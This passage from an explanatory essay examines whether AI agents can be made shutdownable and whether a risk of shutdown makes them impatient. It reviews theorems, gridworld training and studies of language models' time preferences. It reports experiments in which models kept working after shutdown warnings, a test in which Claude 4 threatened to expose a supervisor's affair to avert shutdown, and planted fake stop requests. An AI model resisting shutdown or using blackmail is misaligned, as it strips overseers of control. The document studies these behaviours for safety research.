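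Thorstad objects that this setting leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is informative, because people who urgently want to stop an agent probably have a reason. Suppose an agent expects 50 units of utility from continuing and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If the request raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10%, the expected value of continuing falls from 50 to −55, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thorstad compares this to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which an agent treats people's behaviour as evidence about what they want.

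He also argues that an agent may care about complying. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to shut down. Once asked, such an agent is not indifferent between obeying and interfering with the button, so it violates the condition in the first theorem.

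An agent that learns from a request can still satisfy all the conditions of the theorem about patience. It expects less from later periods, and may now be willing to give something up to bring about shutdown. Thorstad doesn't count this as a fault when the alternative is a catastrophe. An agent that cares about complying might reject Pareto Indifference, since two histories can contain the same utilities and end at the same time even though the agent ignored a request in only one of them. If compliance already counts towards its utility, the theorem still applies, but disobedience becomes one of the disadvantages the agent has to weigh.

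Under the argument from information, a request to stop gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares about whatever worries the people who made the request. An agent that values only discovered facts would learn that its operators fear a catastrophe, but would respond only if the catastrophe threatened its supply of facts. Operators may also want to shut down an agent because they have a better one, in which case the request is not a warning. Thorstad's argument doesn't cover that case, since he restricts it to agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

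It is harder to settle whether agents will care enough about complying. Thornley doubts that training can guarantee this. An aversion to interfering with shutdown might not extend to situations unlike those in training, and an unusually large opportunity might outweigh it. Thorstad replies that agents could fail to do everything people want and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right that Thornley's theorems don't show that agents would be too indifferent for this. But Thornley wants assurance that agents will shut down, and the possibility that they will care about complying doesn't give him that assurance.

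### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley's own solution is to give up Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured by the time until shutdown. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four if shutdown came at the same time with either, but would have no preference between a short history and a long one, however many facts each contained.

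This lack of preference can't be ordinary indifference. Suppose a fact-finding agent is indifferent between three facts in a short history and three in a long one. If it prefers four facts to three in a long history, Transitivity requires it to prefer the long history with four facts to the short one with three. If each history can contain zero to five facts, a short history and a long one can be paired in 36 ways. A complete, transitive agent that always wants more facts could be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference in all 36, because adding a fact to one history doesn't have to make the agent prefer it. In practice, the agent chooses at random when it lacks a preference.

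Thornley proves that, together with some further conditions, this pattern of preferences implies a rule for uncertain situations that he calls Neutrality+. Let u(X|l) be the agent's expected utility from option X if its history turns out to have length l. When two options make the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses the one with the larger

Σ u(X|l)

where the sum runs over those lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so an option gets no credit for making a longer history more likely.

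Suppose that an agent will last for either two periods or five. If it just does its task, each lifespan has a 50% chance, and it earns 2 units over the short one or 10 over the long one. It could instead give up one unit to raise the chance of the long lifespan to 90%, and would then earn 1 unit or 9. This would raise its expected utility from 6 to 8.2, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser would make the trade. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would decline it, because it compares 2 + 10 with 1 + 9.

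Such an agent may still discount the future. If it gives each possible length of life a fixed weight, a reward in period t gets the total weight of all lifespans that reach t. This is survival discounting with weights that the agent's actions can't change, so the agent treats a hazard it can change as if it were fixed. Like the immortal discounter, it will give up nothing to live longer.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tested a way of training such preferences in simple agents. The agents moved around a single gridworld, a small grid of squares, and collected coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the test to neural networks and to grids the agents had not seen in training. Each episode ended after a set number of moves, but every grid contained a square that postponed the ending, so the agent could choose between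 a short episode and a long one.

An agent played each grid 32 times in a row with no memory of its previous attempts. Its reward for a coin of value c on attempt i was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often the agent had already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could have collected in a history of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in the gridworlds. Suppose that in ten attempts an agent has chosen the long history eight times and the short one twice. On its next attempt, the multiplier is 0.73 for another long history and 1.37 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember which length it has overused, its best policy is to choose between them at random with equal chances, then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Dividing by m ensures that long histories don't earn more reward just because they contain more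 coins.

Cullen and colleagues compared these agents with default agents, which they rewarded only for the value of the coins. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested every agent on 200 new grids. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an agent that chooses each of two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

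| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Default, PPO | 0.67 | 0 |
| Default, A2C | 0.64 | 0 |
| Trained for neutrality, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained for neutrality, A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time and the other about 21% would score a neutrality of 0.75, so the choices were far from even. The higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents had done better on the training grids, and the likely explanation is that random choices kept the other agents from relying too much on the details of those grids.

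These tests show that the method can produce roughly the intended choices when the agent knows how long each history will be, but not that the agent will follow Neutrality+ when the lengths are uncertain. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* begins to test the uncertain case with language models.

Thorstad's main objection is that the measure of usefulness doesn't reflect a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short history or 4 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long history collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3, yet both get the highest possible score for usefulness. If the long history offered 1,000 coins instead, the neutral agent would average 501. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores how not paying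 affects his chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the length of its history.

The number of coins lost can be as large as we like, as Thorstad points out, but the proportion lost is limited. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and collects as many coins as it can in each, it collects on average at least half of what it could have collected from the better one. With ten possible lengths, it might collect only a tenth. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, but reply that an agent can maximise its expected number of coins in these grids only by preferring longer histories, which is the preference they are trying to remove.

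The loss could be smaller outside the gridworlds, where an agent can seldom choose exactly how long it will run. Thornley argues that an agent following Neutrality+ would behave much like a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would still have reason to work hard and plan ahead, but no reason to look after her health. An AI agent with such preferences need not neglect its maintenance, as long as shutdown is the only thing that ends its history. If a delivery robot breaks down and nobody shuts it down, its history continues but it delivers nothing, so it has a reason to avoid breakdowns. But if a breakdown also ends its history, the robot won't give up anything to prevent one.

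## Whether AI agents facing shutdown are impatient

Researchers have tested how language models choose between sooner and later rewards, and how they respond to shutdown. The experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly studied these separately, so they don't show whether a higher chance of shutdown makes an AI agent less patient, as survival discounting predicts.

### What could end

"Shutdown" can mean several events, and an agent may have a different chance of surviving each of them.

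- An episode is one attempt at a task during training. It ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps, and then another begins.
- A session is one conversation or job after release. The user can end it at any moment, but the same model may be running thousands of other sessions.
- A deployed model ends when its developer retires it and stops answering requests for it.
- A goal can end while the model keeps running, if the developer retrains the model to pursue something else.

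Whether an agent has reason to discount for the user leaving or for its own retirement depends on its goals. An agent that cares only about the current session has reason to discount for the chance that the user will leave, but not for a retirement next year. For an agent that wants a program to work well for years, neither event is a reason to discount the benefits of code it has already finished.

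Retraining, like shutdown, ends a model's pursuit of its current goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences implied by language models' choices, asked models to compare outcomes that included a future reversal of their own preferences. Larger models were less willing to accept severe reversals. These are stated preferences about hypothetical futures, and the study doesn't claim that current models resist retraining.

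### Retirement dates and stored weights

Anthropic publishes retirement dates for its Claude models. According to its *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic sets a model's retirement date when it "deprecates" the model, or closes it to new customers. Anthropic gives existing customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make told its customers that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would be retired on that date. For models still in normal use, Anthropic lists tentative retirement dates in the form "Not sooner than September 1, 2027".

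This is very different from a constant hazard. A model that knew the policy and had not heard of a retirement date could expect at least 60 more days. After an announcement, it would know its end date. If it had no pure time preference, it would then discount rewards due before that date only for the chance that it would be withdrawn ahead of schedule.

Retirement may not be permanent either. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models when it deprecates them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that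 these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, so retirement may be more likely to be permanent for other companies' models.

Anthropic hopes to make past models available again. If a model put the chance of this at 20%, it would value rewards after its return at a fifth of their full value instead of at zero. But preserving its weights would not help with a goal that needs work while the model is shut down. *Model weight preservation* lists concern about shutdown avoidance among Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights, but suggests that doing so may directly achieve less than it seems to.

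### The discount factor in training

An agent trained with a discount factor γ below 1 need not have a matching time preference. During training, γ controls how much credit an action gets for a later reward, and the algorithm uses this credit to adjust the model's weights. The developer can then discard γ. The agent keeps the tendencies it learned, but several different goals could have produced the same actions in training.

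Suppose an agent gets less reward for finding facts late in an episode. It may come to care less about late facts, or it may just learn to work fast. Its behavior in training would look the same either way, but an agent that had only learned to work fast could still wait for a larger reward when hurrying didn't help. Training on hour-long episodes also doesn't test how an agent would compare benefits next year with benefits in ten years.

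The units don't match either, because training usually measures delay in steps or tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. At a γ of 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00005. A model trained this way could still advise a user to save for retirement, because it learned about pensions from text.

Language models are often trained with the discount factor γ set to 1, so there is no discount within an answer for them to learn. In GRPO, a common method for training them to reason, the grade for a finished answer usually counts equally for every token in it. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their settings.

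The reward itself can also include the value of later outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns rewards from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons between single steps gives each state a reward equal to its long-run value plus a constant.

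An agent with a γ of zero, trained on those rewards, would look only one step ahead but could still choose what is best for Alice in the long run. Marklund and colleagues worry more about an agent that looks far ahead, because it may repeatedly collect the reward for an intermediate step and never reach the goal that made the step useful. In either case, γ is a poor guide to how the agent will treat the future.

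### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Direct tests of language models' patience mostly use money. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a median of about 5.7%. Most models were fairly consistent, and naming the user made little difference.

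These rates needn't reflect any pure time preference. If the user can earn 5% on savings, a good adviser should choose $100 now over $104 next year, even if the adviser and the user care equally about both years. The models were also choosing for someone whose life didn't depend on whether the model kept running.

*Utility Engineering* offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The study takes this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But Sozou showed that an agent with no pure time preference can produce the same curve if it faces a constant hazard whose rate it doesn't know, and a model could also have learned the curve from human text. Choices made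 at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations.

Smaller models discounted the future more steeply than those in *EconEvals*. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that estimates a discounting parameter, k, by fitting a hyperbola to people's choices. The models' k was between a third and an eighth of the human figure of 0.013 a day. Extrapolated to a year, those values make $100 received a year from now worth only about $39 to $63 today, compared with about $95 at the median rate in *EconEvals*. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither result should be taken as the discount rate of language models in general.

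Some models' choices are too erratic to estimate a discount rate from. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the delay got shorter or the premium for waiting got larger. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices involving about 20 cents and delays of one to four weeks. Some models always gave the same answer, and others scattered their answers widely. GPT-4o even discounted more when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

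A prompt can also make an agent impatient. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 19,200 times, and it waited the full 20 simulated minutes in 75.9% of runs. Many of the prompts told it to play a child or someone who craved sweets. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly every agent waited. The "hazard" they report is the chance of giving in during a given minute, not the chance of shutdown. Waiting doubled the reward, so even an agent that discounted at 3% a minute should have waited.

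### Tests that come closer to a hazard

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline for the payout. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller investment could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger one about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Several leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. An agent with a known shutdown date faces a similar problem, but in this test the deadline applied to the investment, not to the model.

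Rios-Sialer and colleagues also made Qwen3-4B favour the longer term by directly altering its internal activity, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. They conclude that developers should control time preference explicitly rather than let it emerge from training.

Mazyaki and colleagues came close to varying a hazard when they told models to imagine being a person in a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Under this prompt, two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, favoured sooner rewards. But the prompt gave no probability of dying, and scarcity alone makes money more useful now. The models were also playing a human whose life was in danger, not considering their own shutdown.

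Two other designs do involve the shutdown of the model or the death of a character it controls. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used a game in which a model could take one, two or three points, but taking three would cause a shutdown. The prompts varied the length of the shutdown but not its probability, and offered no later rewards. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world were told to cross a lethal zone to fetch treasure, and the danger made them less likely to comply. This tests whether an agent will risk its simulated life for a task, but not whether it prefers earlier rewards to later ones.

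None of these studies varied a stated chance of the model's own shutdown while holding the sooner and later rewards fixed.

### Experiments on resisting shutdown

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on shutdown itself, which Thorstad examines in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they were told that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

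Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. With an instruction to comply with shutdown in the prompt, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then eliminated the remaining resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep using the same command. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, because the message made their ending sound more final.

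Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about Schlatter's results: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, most of the resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. The point about one model holds only for the runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted almost every time. But the fact that clearer instructions removed the resistance is strong evidence that much of it came from conflicting instructions.

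Thorstad also describes an earlier test, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The test gave the model a shutdown time and a way to change it, but no choice between earlier and later rewards.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a much broader test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and had a model respond as if the work were its own. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator.

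Non-compliance was uncommon, at 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded sessions with human developers. It was much higher in a smaller set of runs without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in files and data that the agents read. The right response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

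| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

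Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't check, but none that it could. Its willingness to stop evidently depended on whether it believed the request, and it may have valued later rewards the same in both cases.

Doubt that the request was genuine doesn't explain every refusal, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the recorded developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that it was. Some of these agents put the task first or cited nearly complete work that they had yet to submit. When a request included a warning that the token budget was running out, Kimi K3 decided to apply its fix quickly before that happened. This may not be impatience, since a patient agent may also hurry when it will soon be unable to act. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the models' stated reasons may not be the real cause of their behaviour.

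### Why resistance doesn't measure a discount rate

Suppose an agent is 20 steps from finishing a task worth 10 units to it, and gets nothing if it stops. If its discount factor γ is 1, it values continuing at 10 units, and if γ is 0.9 per step, at about 1.2. It is better off continuing in either case, so if nothing else matters to it, it resists shutdown.

Now suppose each agent also values obeying the request at 5 units. The impatient agent stops and the patient one continues. But a patient agent that valued obedience at 20 units would stop too. An observer who knows neither the value of the task nor the value of obedience can't work out γ from whether the agent stops. Thornley's theorem links patience to how much an agent will give up to influence its shutdown, but the agents in these tests did not have to give up measured amounts of early reward.

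It is hard to tell from the timing of the requests whether agents are impatient. If agents discount steeply, they should resist more towards the end of a task, when the reward for finishing is closer. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. But an agent with no time preference might also resist more near the end, because it is more certain of success or has less work left. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it became less suspicious of the requests.

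These tests also lack the hazard, because the agent has already been ordered to stop and must decide whether to obey. Survival discounting concerns earlier choices, made while shutdown is only a possibility.

### An experiment that would measure it

A better experiment would test survival discounting by having an agent choose between a benefit now and a larger one later, with a risk of shutdown in between. Suppose the agent manages food for a shelter over a series of simulated days. It can order 100 meals for today or a larger number for 30 days from now. The shelter will be equally full on both days, and nobody can store or resell the meals. Each night, the agent has a stated chance of being shut down for good, which it can't influence. The experimenters find how many later meals the agent considers as good as 100 today, then repeat the test with other probabilities.

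In half the runs, the later meals arrive only if the agent is still running to confirm the order. In the other half, they arrive automatically, even if the agent has been shut down. This combines the two tests that separate a hazard from a pure time preference: changing the hazard and offering rewards that don't depend on survival.

Existing studies suggest some precautions. The prompt shouldn't give the agent a human character, and the experimenters should swap the order of the options. They should also check that the agent prefers 150 meals to 100 on the same day, and that it understands the risk. In *EconEvals*, models that received an interest rate to follow chose correctly at least 94% of the time, which shows that many models can do this kind of arithmetic. In a similar check, the experimenters would tell the agent to maximise the expected number of meals.

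Risk aversion over the agent's lifetime total can also cause discounting, so it needs a separate control. The runs without a hazard should have a stated end date after the later meals arrive, such as day 40, which removes this reason to favour today as well.

The table shows how many meals 30 days from now would match 100 meals today for four kinds of risk-neutral agent. The agent with a pure time preference has a γ of 0.98 per day and cares about the meals whether or not it is running. The last agent ignores the hazard and applies a fixed 20% premium it learned from text.

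| Agent | Must confirm: 2% hazard | Must confirm: 1% | Must confirm: none | Automatic: 2% hazard | Automatic: 1% | Automatic: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pure time preference, cares about meals after its shutdown | 183 | 135 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No pure time preference, cares only about meals while it is running | 183 | 135 | 100 | 183 | 135 | 100 |
| Pure time preference | 336 | 248 | 183 | 183 | 183 | 183 |
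| Learned premium | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

If the hazard is the only source of impatience, then when the agent has to confirm the order, the smallest later amount it accepts should fall towards 100 as the hazard falls, reaching about 103 at a hazard of 0.1% a day. With automatic delivery, an agent that cares about the shelter after its own shutdown should accept anything over 100 at every hazard. An agent that cares only about what happens while it is running should behave the same way in both halves of the experiment.

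An agent with a pure time preference would also ask for fewer meals as the hazard fell, but its number would level off at 183 instead of 100. A drop in the number therefore wouldn't be enough to show that an agent had no pure time preference. If the number didn't change at all when the agent had to confirm the order, the agent would be ignoring its chance of shutdown, and its preference for meals today would need another explanation.
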